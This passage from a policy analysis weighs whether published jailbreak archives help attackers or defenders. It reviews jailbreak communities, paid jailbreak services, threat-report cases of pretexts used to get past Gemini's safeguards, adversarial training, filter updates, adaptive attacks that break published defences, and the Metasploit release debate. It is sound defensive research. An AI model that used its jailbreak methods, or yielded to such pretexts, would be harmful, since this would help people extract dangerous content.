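One of the 28 jailbreaks used GCG suffixes from a precomputed dataset, and these caused almost no loss of accuracy on any of the models. The main difficulty with stored suffixes is therefore getting the model to answer at all. Suppose a model normally gets 80% of questions right. A stored suffix that works 3% of the time with no loss of accuracy would yield correct answers to 2.4% of questions. A fresh attack that works 85% of the time with a 33% relative loss of accuracy would yield correct answers to about 46%.

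Boundary Point Jailbreaking got past the filter almost every time and reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only about 2%. Anyone who obtained its attack strings while they still worked could have used nearly the full ability of the model without the skill or computing time needed to find them.

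## Who uses jailbreaks that circulate in public

People began posting hand-written jailbreaks on Reddit and Discord soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, well before anyone published an archive of computed ones. Copying one of these posts saves an attacker the same work as copying a string from a research archive. Records of who wrote, sold and pasted the hand-written jailbreaks are therefore the most direct evidence available of which attackers a published collection of computed ones might bring in.

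### The people who posted them

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared between December 2022 and December 2023, drawing on three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three websites that collect prompts, and two existing datasets. They identified 1,405 of the prompts as jailbreaks, relying mainly on the posters' own labels. Three people checked a sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly on which were jailbreaks.

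These jailbreaks came from 803 accounts, of which 632 posted only one. Another 28 accounts kept posting for more than 100 days and shared about nine each. The most active account shared 36 over 250 days and soon moved on from GPT-3.5 to newer models. Shen and colleagues concluded that most of the people who wrote them were amateurs, and noticed that commenters often discussed whether a jailbreak worked.

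They also sorted the prompts into 131 groups with similar wording, which the paper calls "communities", though they are groups of texts, not people. About nine in ten contained fewer than nine prompts. On average, two accounts shared each of these small groups over 42 days, while 24 accounts shared each of the 11 largest over 208 days.

One group of jailbreak prompts that started on Discord took 109 days to reach websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Shen and colleagues found posters explicitly asking others to keep the prompts off public platforms to avoid detection. These posters evidently expected publicity to shorten a jailbreak's life, which the entry model represents as the fall from p₀ to p₁.

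The number of people who used the prompts is much harder to estimate. Reddit's main jailbreaking forum gained 12,800 members in six months, but the jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues collected there were posted by only 183 accounts. The other members may have been attackers, researchers or people who were just curious.

### How long the prompts worked

Shen and colleagues tested 55 jailbreak prompts from the 11 largest groups on 390 questions that OpenAI's rules barred its models from answering. GPT-3.5 answered 68.5% of the time with a jailbreak and 41.0% without one. Five prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of them had been online for over 240 days.

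The tests used versions of the two models from March 2023, so the 240-day figure shows only how long the text had been available, not how long it had worked on ChatGPT. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT on 6 November 2023, 39 of the 55 prompts succeeded less than 10% of the time. But changing a tenth of the words in the most effective prompts raised their success rate from 47.7% to 85.7%. The update therefore did more to stop people who only pasted prompts than people who could edit them.

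These success rates no longer hold. Published disguises almost never worked in Franco's 2026 tests, so a beginner who copies an old prompt is much less likely to get an answer from a leading model today than in 2023.

### Jailbreaks as a service

Some people sold access to a model that would comply, so their customers did not have to find a prompt. In *Malla*, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) searched 13,353 listings on nine underground markets and forums. They found 14 services, run by 11 sellers, that offered to write malware, phishing emails or scam websites with a language model. They also found 198 free projects for the same purposes on Poe and FlowGPT, two ordinary websites where anyone can publish a chatbot built on another company's model.

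Most of the paid services charged by the month, from about $65 to $199, though one sold 50 messages for 78 cents. For comparison, a conventional computer worm cost $399 on the same forums. Lin and colleagues traced two cryptocurrency addresses through which WormGPT, the best-known service, received $28,325 in less than two months in 2023. The money came in 84 payments, so at most 84 customers paid through those addresses. Some of them may have received nothing. The researchers paid for WormGPT and two other services and never got access, and other buyers complained of the same thing.

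Lin and colleagues obtained nine of the services. Four used models that answered without a jailbreak, including two older OpenAI models. Three relied on jailbreak prompts, and BadGPT used GPT-3.5, which has safeguards. Lin and colleagues list the ninth, EscapeGPT, among the services with unfiltered models, but its network traffic pointed to GPT-3.5 with a jailbreak. Their classification has no category for stolen access, so it's unclear whether the sellers paid for their own accounts.

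Jailbreaks were much more common among the free projects. All but two of these 198 projects used commercial models, mostly GPT-3.5, and Lin and colleagues recovered 179 jailbreak prompts from them. The prompts' vocabulary was similar to that of public jailbreaks, but this doesn't prove that their writers copied public ones.

The evidence of copying is stronger for EscapeGPT. Its prompt gave the model the same role as a prompt on JailbreakChat, a public website that stopped updating after May 2023. EscapeGPT went on sale that August, so the seller probably adapted the public prompt. If so, the seller charged $64.98 a month for a version of a free jailbreak. Buyers presumably paid for convenience or because they didn't know that something similar was free, not because they lacked processor time.

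FlowGPT also published how often people used each project. The malicious ones averaged 10,603 uses, nearly three times the average for 100 popular ordinary projects. Using one required no skill in writing jailbreaks, so stored prompts probably let many people who would not have written a jailbreak get forbidden answers. But FlowGPT's count doesn't show how many people were involved or how many intended to commit a crime.

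The paid services' answers were often poor. Lin and colleagues had the services write 50 exploits for two known software vulnerabilities, and none worked. Survey participants recognised 78% of the services' phishing emails and 69% of those from other sources. The researchers also found no match for the services' output in collections of real malware and phishing, but this was a weak test because a model seldom writes exactly the same program twice. Current models are far more capable, so a jailbreak that works today could be much more useful to an attacker than these services were.

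### What threat reports record

AI companies can see what attackers type, and some publish what they find. Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) describes how government-backed hackers from more than 20 countries used its chatbot, Gemini. In a "handful of cases", attackers pasted in a public jailbreak and added their own request, such as one for ransomware, and Gemini refused. One group used a public prompt to ask for code that would flood a website with traffic, tried a different prompt when that failed, and left when the second one failed too.

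These groups could presumably have afforded a gradient search on a small model, but they tried something free and gave up quickly. Google saw no persistent attempts to develop new attacks on the model. The hackers didn't need a jailbreak for much of what they wanted, such as translating text, correcting code or looking up published vulnerabilities.

Later cases mostly involve simple pretexts. In November 2025, Google described attackers who posed as students or researchers to get past safeguards. In May 2026, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported that a group seeking help finding vulnerabilities had told Gemini to act as a security expert and claimed to be auditing a device. The attackers seem to have written these pretexts themselves, which takes little skill and no computing power.

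The same report describes PromptSpy, Android malware that carries a stored jailbreak. It sends Gemini a description of what is on the screen to get instructions on where to tap. Its fixed prompt begins by giving the model a harmless role to get past the safety filters. Google does not say where the prompt came from. Whoever wrote it had to write it only once, because every copy of the malware could use the same text.

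Google has also seen attackers experimenting with a public file on GitHub that condenses 85,000 past software vulnerabilities into a plug-in for Anthropic's Claude. The plug-in was meant to help the model find flaws in code, not to stop it refusing requests. But the experiments show that attackers look through public repositories for material to use with AI models, so they could find a research archive of jailbreaks there too.

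Attackers put a lot of effort into getting accounts. Google found groups using public software to register premium accounts automatically and to pool accounts from several AI companies. In the entry model, this reduces k, because losing an account matters less to someone who has others. In March 2026, criminals compromised LiteLLM, a program for connecting to AI models, and may also have obtained other customers' access keys. These methods make it easier to keep using a model, but attackers still need a way to get it to comply.

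The trade in ready-made services has also continued. In February 2026, Google reported an "underground jailbreak ecosystem" that included a service called Xanthorox. None of the cases described here involved an input that an attacker had computed or that Google traced to a research dataset. However, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft also publish threat reports, and they may have seen cases that Google did not.

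### Whether computing was ever the barrier

Before language models became popular, security researchers had already noticed that attackers prefer methods that take little effort. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) set out to explain why companies worried so little about the attacks that academics were studying. People from industry had told them at a 2022 seminar that "real attackers guess".

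Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI, and found no incident caused by an adversarial example. In their phishing-detector study, described earlier, most of the pages that the detector could not classify confidently were unlike anything in its training data. The others used tricks, such as blurred images, that had been known for decades.

The second case was Facebook's spam detection, which has several layers. The early ones block attacks at scale, including attempts to learn about the system by sending it many queries. Spammers have to get past every layer, and they don't get immediate feedback they could use to adjust the next attempt. A search that works well against a single model in a laboratory could be nearly useless against this system.

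The third case was a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their own expertise. The third-place team's method may have been better for an attacker who values time more than queries.

Researchers rarely count the time people spend on an attack. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, and defences against them, at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none included human effort. They argue that attackers choose the cheapest method that achieves their aim, and that researchers should estimate the whole cost before deciding which threats matter.

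If they are right, publishing the results of an expensive search does little to help the attackers we know about unless the stored attack works better than their free methods. Those attackers would never have paid for such a search themselves. The state-backed hackers who pasted public prompts into Gemini fit this account well, as do the customers who paid for ready-made services.

But studies of attackers don't include anyone who was kept out by the need to compute an attack, so it's risky to infer from them that this need keeps nobody out. People who attack by guessing are, by definition, people who found something guessing could achieve. Someone who wanted detailed help with a chemical weapon from a well-protected model, but could not afford the $14,000 or more that FAR.AI estimated, would leave at most a few refused requests.

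The evidence also comes from systems that simple tricks could still defeat. Attackers had little reason to run a search against a phishing detector that a blurred logo could fool. They may have more reason now that the leading language models refuse nearly all requests disguised in well-known ways. Apruzzese and colleagues were also cautious about their main claim. Their presentation ended by asking whether real attackers compute gradients and answering, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

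### What detection may miss

Incident records contain only what somebody noticed. The phishing study shares this limitation because it looked at pages that the detector classified with low confidence. A page optimised to look harmless might have passed with high confidence and never entered the sample.

Google's 2025 report has a different gap. Its analysts looked at how government-backed groups they were already tracking used Gemini. This is a good way to learn how experienced hackers behave, but it would miss first-time attackers using downloaded jailbreaks, who matter most when judging the effect of a release.

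The absence of cases is stronger evidence for some types of attack than for others. An operator that searched its logs for GCG's conspicuous suffixes should find many of the people using them, so finding none would be fairly good evidence that few people used them on its service. Finding no computed attacks written in ordinary language would be much weaker evidence, because these can look just like something a person wrote.

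### Agents as a substitute for stored attacks

A newcomer may soon be able to attack a model without knowing how to write a jailbreak or having a file of finished ones. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) describes a study in which 92 people with varied expertise wrote jailbreaks, and then a prototype that generated them automatically. PAIR and TAP already automate the writing as well. Given a short instruction, an AI agent could also set up the software, test the prompts and revise those that fail.

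Attackers already use agents against ordinary software. In May 2026, Google described a suspected Chinese group that used agents to find and check weaknesses in the systems of two Asian companies, with little human supervision. By November, Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) was describing a broader shift towards autonomous attacks. The agents in the May cases looked for software flaws, not jailbreaks, but the work is similar enough that an agent able to do one can probably attempt the other.

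In the entry model's earlier example, publication improved the novice's expected result by $295, mostly because making the attack would have taken $300 worth of effort. Suppose an agent could do that work for $10. The novice would then expect $220 − k without the published attack and $225 − k with it, so publication would add only $5. Nearly everyone who might have attacked because of the published file would already be able to attack without it.

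Newly generated attacks can also work better than stored ones, as TAP's did in Franco's tests. Someone whose agent could run TAP would have little reason to start with an archive from 2024.

However, agents cost money to run. They replace the attacker's skill with computing, which helps most when the search for an attack is short. On the models that are most expensive to break, an agent might make the attack possible only for beginners who can afford a long search, and others would still need a precomputed attack. As agents improve, old archives of attacks on weak models should matter less, while a newly published attack on a well-protected model could matter more than it does now.

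### What would count as a new attacker

To show that a research dataset brought in a new attacker, an operator would first have to find a distinctive input from the dataset in logs from after its release. A GCG suffix is distinctive enough because two searches are very unlikely to produce the same long string by chance. If the input were a popular role-play prompt, the user could have copied it from Reddit instead.

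The user's history matters as well. An account that had sent many failed variations probably belonged to someone already trying to attack. One that started with the finished string might belong to a newcomer, but it might also belong to an experienced attacker with a new account or a researcher running a test, so the operator would need other information about the person. The operator would also need reason to think that the person had no other free method that worked on the same model at the time, and the model would have to give an answer the person could use.

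None of the cases described here meets this standard. The hackers in Google's 2025 report copied public jailbreaks, but they were experienced, the prompts failed, and Google did not trace the prompts to a research dataset. EscapeGPT's seller probably adapted a public prompt, but that prompt came from a website for hobbyists. The people who used FlowGPT's malicious projects are the closest to new attackers, since many probably could not or would not have written the prompts themselves. But other amateurs wrote most of what they used, and nobody has shown what the users did with the answers.

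## What defenders have done with published attacks

HarmBench and JailbreakBench both justified releasing attacks partly by saying it would help defenders. Defenders publish far more about their work than attackers do, so this claim is easier to check than claims about new attackers. Published attacks have helped companies update filters and researchers compare defences. They have helped much less with training models to resist attacks, which seems to require fresh ones.

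### Training models to resist attacks

In adversarial training, developers train a model on attacks until it refuses them. The simplest way is to use a fixed list of attacks, but Mazeika and colleagues noted that an earlier experiment with this method had poor results. A model trained this way may learn to refuse little beyond the attacks on the list.

Their own method, R2D2, changes the attacks as the model changes. It keeps a pool of 180 attacks and repeats one cycle 500 times. Each cycle picks eight attacks from the pool, improves them with five steps of GCG against the current model, and then updates the model to reduce the sum of three penalties:

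L = L_away + L_toward + L_ordinary

- L_away = −log(1 − P(target | attack))
- L_toward = −log P(refusal | attack)

P is the probability the model assigns to a reply. The target is the compliant reply that GCG is optimized to produce, so L_away grows as compliance becomes more likely, and L_toward grows as a standard refusal becomes less likely. L_ordinary is the usual penalty for errors on everyday conversations, which keeps the model useful. Every 50 cycles, a fifth of the pool restarts from scratch to add variety. The process took 16 hours on eight A100 processors, or about $140 to $640 at the rental prices given earlier.

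GCG succeeded on 5.9% of requests to the resulting model, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B, one of the most resistant models until then. The model also resisted every attack Mazeika and colleagues tried better than Zephyr 7B, which shares its base model but did not go through R2D2. The improvement was smaller for attacks that work differently from GCG, including PAIR and TAP, so Mazeika and colleagues suggested that training might need several kinds of attack. On MT-Bench, a test of general knowledge and conversation, the model scored 6.0, while an ordinary chat model from the same base scored 6.5.

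R2D2 is only weak evidence for publishing stored attacks, because its training didn't use a stored set. Anyone repeating that training has to run GCG throughout, and HarmBench's archive could at most supply the starting pool.

An archive is even less useful for newer methods. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) skips the slow search for words and alters the numbers that represent a prompt inside the model. R2D2's training took 299 times as much computation, and the newer method gave substantially better protection against text attacks, with marginally lower scores on standard tests of usefulness. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) interferes with the internal features that a model relies on to refuse. It reports protection similar to or better than that of earlier adversarial training, with about 1,700 times less computation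 than R2D2.

In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) point out that simple rewordings still get past models trained in these ways. They blame training that covers too few of the prompts people might write. A large public archive could supply some of the missing variety, but Hu and colleagues get it from a second language model, which can produce as much as they need.

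### Filters that learn from a few examples

A filter is easier to update than a model, and a few examples of an attack may be enough to update it. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers expect some jailbreaks to succeed, watch for them, and quickly block the whole class each one belongs to.

To test this, the researchers showed a filter as little as one successful example of each of six jailbreak strategies. A language model then made 1,000 attempts per strategy to write similar jailbreaks for other harmful requests, and the researchers retrained the filter on the results along with harmless prompts. Across three target models, the attack success rate fell more than 240-fold for new attacks of the same kinds and more than 15-fold for altered versions that the filter had not seen. The filter refused only slightly more harmless requests than before. Much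 of the benefit came from the generated jailbreaks. Attacks still succeeded about 12% of the time after retraining on the original examples alone, compared with 1.3% after retraining with all the variations.

If one example is enough to start with, a developer doesn't need a public archive. A researcher can send the example privately, and the developer can generate the rest. Publication mainly helps operators the researcher would not have thought to contact.

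Peng and colleagues assumed that an operator could recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards. They warn that a quick fix helps little if a single answer could cause great harm. It works better against misuse that takes many exchanges, because the operator has time to step in.

By 2026, Sangfor Technologies, a security company in Shenzhen, was using a similar system in a commercial product. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe how Sangfor's staff collect new jailbreak techniques from customers, internal tests, security forums and recent research papers. Staff give the system a description and at least 30 examples of a technique, and it generates about 4,000 training samples and retrains a small filter. This takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, whereas doing it by hand took 40 to 90 hours. The count starts when staff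 begin to confirm a threat, so it excludes the time before anyone noticed the attack.

From April to June 2026, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without staff having to take over. Some of the threats were new kinds of harmful content, such as help with gambling, rather than jailbreaks. The system failed on an attack in a language for which it could not write good training data.

Ming and colleagues also used published attacks to check that the filter had not just memorised Sangfor's own examples. They recreated three jailbreaks from academic papers and kept them out of the training data. The filter's F1 score, which falls when the filter misses attacks or blocks harmless requests, rose from 71–82 to 92–97 out of 100.

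In *GuardrailAgent*, Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested a filter that gathers jailbreaks from public datasets, summarises the methods in research papers, and compares each new request with both. It detected 93.9% of attacks on ChatGLM3-6B, an older downloadable model, while Meta's ready-made filter, Llama Guard 4, detected 72.0%. It caught every prompt based on two well-known role-play templates, which is unsurprising because public collections contain them. It caught only 70–77% of PAIR's prompts, which vary much more in wording.

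The program has drawbacks for a busy service. It wrongly flagged 1.6% of harmless requests, compared with 0.1% for Llama Guard 4, and it adds about 7 to 10 seconds to each exchange. All three models tested were old and had weak built-in safeguards, so a newer model might already refuse many of the attacks the program caught.

### Using the same attacks to compare defences

If two groups test their defences with separate searches, the defence with the better score may have faced a weaker search. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which introduces a set of testing tools, reports that correcting faults in how earlier tools handled text raised GCG's success rate by up to 28% on some models, with the model, requests and attack method unchanged. A group using the faulty tools would have overestimated its defence. Testing every defence on the same stored inputs removes this source of error from the comparison,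 though any weakness in the original search carries over to those inputs.

The groups also have to agree on what counts as a successful attack. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tried five families of attack on seven small models and found that the models' ranking depended on how it measured success. So besides sharing the attacks, the groups all need to use a judge that has proved reliable.

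Stored attacks also become less useful as tests when developers train on them or newer models learn to refuse them. In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) designed a test set that researchers could replace regularly. They took 200 requests from HarmBench and ran four existing attack methods on four small downloadable models. They tried every resulting prompt on all four and kept the 500 that worked on the most models.

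On ten other models, these prompts succeeded 81.8% of the time on average, compared with 53.1% for 500 prompts chosen at random from the same pool and 18.4% for HarmBench's plain requests. Selection alone therefore raised the success rate substantially. More than 60% of the selected prompts worked on OpenAI's o1, a much larger model than any of the four used to choose them.

A set of prompts that nearly all work is not always best for ranking models, because the models may all do about equally badly. The selected prompts clearly separated 71% of model pairs, while the random ones separated 87%. Choosing the best prompts for each request in turn gave a compromise, with a 73.3% success rate and 84% of pairs separated.

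To test whether the set could be replaced, Zhang and colleagues built another without using any of the original 500 prompts. The two sets' rankings of the ten models had a Kendall correlation of 0.822, so they differed on only four of the 45 pairs. Researchers could therefore replace an old set and keep the rankings largely comparable.

However, attackers would also like to download a prompt that works on many models. By Zhang and colleagues' own results, someone who took a prompt from the finished set would have had a noticeably better attack than someone who ran the public attack code and picked a prompt at random. They overlook this advantage when they argue that their work poses little risk because the code for all the attacks was already public.

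### Attackers who adapt to the defence

A defence can stop almost every stored attack and still be easy to break. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

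A benchmark's stored attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two defences that add instructions to the prompt, while adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a defence that trains the model on examples of attacks, stored attacks succeeded 2% of the time and adapted ones 96%. Another defence, RPO, uses previously generated attacks to find a protective instruction, and a public archive would make that kind of work easier. Adapted attacks succeeded against RPO up to 98% of the time.

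Even a carefully chosen set of stored attacks can make a defence look safer than it is. Of the ten models in Zhang and colleagues' tests, the most resistant was protected by a technique called circuit breakers, or representation rerouting, and only 7% of the selected prompts succeeded against it. Nasr and colleagues broke the same kind of defence on 100% of HarmBench requests.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attacks plenty of computing power, and their attacks on filters used information about how confident the filter was, which an outsider usually can't see. They tested whether each defence could be broken, not how hard that would be, so their figures don't measure how often ordinary attackers would succeed. But they also held a competition in which more than 500 participants together beat every defence they faced, despite having limited information about it.

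People who can only paste in a published attack are easier to stop. Nasr and colleagues accept that filters, though they fail against determined attackers, can block some unsophisticated or opportunistic ones.

In the entry model's earlier example, a novice using a published attack had a 45% chance of winning $500, so attacking was worthwhile if the other costs, k, were below $225. If the operator updated its filter and cut that chance 15-fold, as Peng and colleagues did for altered attacks, it would fall to 3%, and attacking would be worthwhile only if k were below $15. A quick update could therefore remove most of the incentive that publication had created. Until the operator updates the filter, if it ever does, that incentive remains.

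Developers can also use stored attacks to expose a bad defence without a compute-intensive search for new ones, since a filter that lets through jailbreaks anyone can download has a problem. For example, Chang and colleagues took attacks from two existing collections and found that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only about 40% of those aimed at ChatGLM3-6B. Passing such a test is much weaker evidence than failing it, so a sensible developer would use stored attacks to rule out weak designs and then test the remaining ones with adaptive attacks.

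Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used a fixed set of jailbreaks to compare some of its filter designs. Human testers then attacked the finished system as part of a programme that took more than 1,700 hours. No tester found one jailbreak that drew fully detailed answers to all eight target questions. The system flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic, down from 0.38% for an earlier generation.

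Stored attacks are less informative about the strongest models. Most of the weaknesses that *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* found in recent Claude models appeared under adaptive attacks rather than fixed disguises. Nearly all these models would score well against an old archive, so their scores would reveal little about which one was safer.

### Which defenders need the stored files

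Defenders gain little from attacks they could easily have made themselves, and Anthropic could probably have easily made most of the attacks in the public archives. Human testers sent about 1.5 million queries to three versions of its filters, and Cunningham and colleagues trained the filters on artificial examples generated from written rules about dangerous content. HarmBench's stored attacks on small models from 2024 would add very little to those queries and examples.

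Large companies do sometimes use published attacks, though. Nasr and colleagues cite Meta's Llama team and xAI as reusing known attack prompts in their evaluations. The Anthropic study of jailbroken models' accuracy, described earlier, included GCG suffixes from a precomputed dataset. These companies could have paid for their own searches, so the public files probably saved them some time but weren't necessary for the work.

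Smaller companies have more to gain from published attacks, but they may not need thousands of finished ones. Sangfor's system starts with a description and about 30 examples, which a research paper could provide without a large archive. Sangfor's staff made most of its original training data, and the company filled gaps in that data with samples from public safety benchmarks.

University researchers could save the most relative to their budgets, but it isn't clear how many use the published attacks. Zhang and colleagues took HarmBench's requests and generated new attacks, and Nasr and colleagues did the same when they tested defences against jailbreaks. Peng and colleagues used JailbreakBench's judge but made their own attacks. Papers may therefore cite either benchmark for its requests or scoring method, which its developers could have released without the attacks.

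*AdversariaLLM* also reports that uptake of earlier attack frameworks "has so far been limited", with many researchers still writing their own code for each project. Those who do reuse stored attacks can overestimate a new defence, because old suffixes like the ones that mostly failed for Ball and colleagues would make almost any defence look good.

Outside auditors may have the strongest case for using stored attacks, since many lack the resources for a long search and need to test several companies' models with the same prompts. A set like Zhang and colleagues' would let them do that with 500 prompts per model. But they would need a recent set, and would still have to try some adaptive attacks before calling a model safe.

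## Metasploit and the dispute over releasing attack tools

Computer security specialists argued about whether to publish finished attacks long before anyone released a collection of jailbreaks. These attacks, called exploits, are code or procedures that take advantage of a software flaw. Much of the argument has been about Metasploit, a free program that lets people use exploits they did not write. It came out in 2003, so there has been plenty of time to see who uses it and similar tools.

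### What Metasploit made easier

HD Moore started writing Metasploit while working at a small security firm. His team did penetration testing, which means breaking into clients' systems, with their permission, to find weak points. Moore recalled in *Metasploit and Money* (2010) that the team relied on a large, untidy stock of public and semi-underground code, and that three attempts to organize it had not solved the problem. His managers said there was no time to build something better, so he did it for fun, at first as a game in which the target network was the map and the exploits were the weapons.

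Public exploit code was often hard to reuse. Much of it had fixed memory addresses and outdated components, and its writers had not documented limits that anyone adapting it needed to know. Moore rewrote exploits to a common design that separated the code that breaks into a machine from the payload, the code that runs once inside. According to Fisher's *Open-Source Tool Roots Out More Exploits* (2005), a user could pick a flaw, a target version and a payload from lists, type in an address and launch the attack with a few clicks. The user still needed some skill to find a vulnerable machine and choose a suitable payload.

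Metasploit reduced m, the skill and hours that attackers had to supply themselves. It did not reduce c, the computing time, because running an exploit of this kind already took hardly any. Metasploit is therefore a good test of what happens when a release removes the need for expertise, but it is weak evidence about releases that spare people a search that takes a lot of computing.

The collection grew quickly, as Rapid7's *Metasploit Hits 1000 Exploits* (2012) records.

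| Date | Version | Exploits included |
|---|---|---|
| 6 October 2003 | 1.0 | 11 |
| 7 April 2004 | 2.0 | 18 |
| 27 March 2007 | 3.0 | 177 |
| 1 August 2011 | 4.0 | 716 |
| 7 December 2012 | 4.5 | 1,000 |

The security company Rapid7 bought the project in 2009 and paid people to work on it full time, though outsiders still wrote more than half of the exploits. New exploits rose from about one a month in the first six months to about four a week by 2012.

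### The dispute over release

Most people ignored version 1.0 or told Moore to give up, but version 2.0 worked well enough to worry them. *Security tool more harmful than helpful?* (Lemos, 2004) reported reactions in the week of version 2.0's release. Peter Lindstrom, research director at the consultancy Spire Security, expected the tool to interest about ten serious researchers and 10,000 "kiddies", with companies' security staff caught in the middle. The research firm Forrester had found that attacks multiplied once somebody wrote a script to exploit a flaw.

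Stephen Northcutt of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, replied that attackers were already writing exploits by hand, so the tool changed nothing for them and saved defenders a lot of coding. Moore accepted that Metasploit would make flaws easier to exploit. But he argued that many organisations did not install patches until a working exploit existed, and that administrators needed to demonstrate the danger to get money for repairs. His team was also adding signatures to help security products recognise attacks made with the tool.

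Northcutt and Lindstrom were talking about different groups of attackers. Those who could write exploits had what Shevlane and Dafoe later called counterfactual possession, but that did not address Lindstrom's worry about the much larger number who could not write them.

Moore addressed those people more directly in 2005, when he told Fisher that most of Metasploit's exploits were based on code that was already public. In a handful of cases his team had published first, he said, but underground groups turned out to have had their own version for some time. This is hard to reconcile with two of his other statements. His announcement of version 2.0, *Metasploit Framework 2.0 Released!* (2004), advertised that many of its exploits were the only public ones or improved on the others. His 2010 history describes typical public exploit code as "useless in a professional environment" until somebody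 repaired it. If a professional had trouble with that code, many beginners could not have used it, even though they could download it.

TechTarget's *Metasploit Review* asked the two sides again when Metasploit was nearly ten years old, and their views had shifted a little. Lindstrom now accepted that an organisation could reduce its own risk by testing itself with Metasploit, but he thought the tool increased overall risk because attackers could strike before most organisations had patched. Marcus Ranum of Tenable Network Security had once been sure that Metasploit increased risk, but had come to think that easier attacks also pushed system owners to improve their defences. He doubted that anyone knew enough to say which effect was larger.

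Joshua Corman of Akamai summed up the worry about beginners in what he called HD Moore's Law: "Casual attacker power grows at the rate of Metasploit." He offered it as theory, and nobody in the debate had measured it. Moore said about 65,000 people a month downloaded the installer, which shows that the tool was popular but not how many of those people were attackers.

### A study of attacks after each release

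In *Empirical Study of the Impact of Metasploit-Related Attacks*, Ramirez-Silva and Dacier (2007) made an early attempt to measure who was using Metasploit. They expected to find script kiddies, and chose Metasploit because security specialists agreed that it was the tool an unskilled attacker would use.

Their data came from honeypots, decoy computers that record whoever tries to attack them. The Leurré.com project had run these for almost four years and had about 50 sensors in 30 countries, each watching three internet addresses. The project sorted the recordings into about 150,000 clusters. The attacking addresses in each cluster had behaved in much the same way towards a sensor, so they were probably running the same program.

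The researchers attacked one of their own sensors in a laboratory with every exploit and payload in Metasploit 2.7, which produced about 4,000 recordings of what the sensor saw. They then looked for clusters that used the same network ports in the same order as a recording, hit the same number of machines and sent a similar number of packets. About 19,000 clusters matched, which was far too many. A few exploits matched thousands of clusters each, probably because many unrelated programs attacked the same popular ports.

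Ramirez-Silva and Dacier used release dates to pick out the clusters that really came from Metasploit. They applied three filters in turn, each to the clusters that remained.

| Filter | Main condition | Clusters kept |
|---|---|---|
| First | Busiest day fell within five days of the exploit's first release | 700 |
| Second | Busiest day fell within five days of a later Metasploit release | About 1,300 |
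| Third | First appeared within two days of any of eight Metasploit releases | 80 |

The first filter also required a cluster either to be new around the release or to have a day in that period when its activity was well above average. In the 700 clusters that passed, attacks peaked the day after release and had mostly ended a day after that. Some had begun before the official release. The attacks came from more than 70 countries.

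The researchers had expected that if the attackers were a crowd of novices, use of a new exploit would build gradually as word spread, then peak and fade over days or weeks. They saw only short bursts, so they concluded that the attackers were a limited number of well-organised people who watched for new releases and probably used networks of hijacked computers to try each exploit worldwide.

### How far the honeypot study supports its conclusion

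The first two filters partly create the apparent pattern. Clusters whose busiest day came more than five days from a release were excluded, so the curve would miss attacks by novices who took two weeks to hear about an exploit and start using it. Attacks that peaked on the second day and faded over three weeks could have passed the filter, but no such pattern appears. The shortness of the bursts is therefore better evidence than their timing.

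This report's own rough calculation estimates how many of the matches could be coincidence. If each cluster's busiest day fell at random in about 1,400 days of recording, the first filter's 11-day window would catch 0.8% of the 19,000 clusters, or about 150. It caught 700, so coincidence alone is a poor explanation. The second filter used up to seven later releases, whose windows add up to as many as 77 days. It could catch about 1,000 of the remaining clusters by chance, and it kept about 1,300. These figures are only a guide, because real clusters don't peak independently of one another, but the second group looks like much weaker evidence than the first.

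The second group's highest peak, oddly, came the day before a release. Ramirez-Silva and Dacier traced it to a single exploit, used from almost 230 addresses. The filter considered only releases that came after an exploit's first appearance, so these attackers were not getting early access to something new. Publicity for the release can't explain the peak either, because the attacks came before it. The attacks reached only two of the roughly 50 sensors, in France and Luxembourg, so they don't look like a worldwide scan.

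The third filter is the best check because it allowed a cluster's busiest day to come at any time. Its curve also shows a burst just after release. But it added only 80 clusters, and each still had to start near a release.

Even a real burst may have had another cause. If most of Metasploit's exploits drew on code that was already public, as Moore said, other programs attacking the same flaws were probably in circulation when Metasploit's versions came out. Port numbers and packet counts can't reliably distinguish those programs from Metasploit. Some of the attackers may have been reacting to news of the flaw, which would also explain why they started before Metasploit's release.

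The sensors were unlikely to record novices. They covered only about 150 addresses in total, so they mostly recorded people scanning huge numbers of machines. They would almost certainly have missed someone who used Metasploit against a school or a former employer. Ramirez-Silva and Dacier point out that beginners would probably prefer Metasploit's graphical interface, which could not easily be used to attack many machines at once. The sensors also imitated real computers only superficially, and the study had to leave out exploits that wait for a victim to connect, since these sent the sensors no traffic.

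The recordings also don't show how many people were behind the internet addresses. A few hundred addresses could belong to one criminal with hijacked computers or to a few hundred separate people. The study is fairly good evidence that some attackers picked up new exploits within a day or two and used them automatically on a large scale, but it is weak evidence that novices stayed away.

### The argument over offensive security tools

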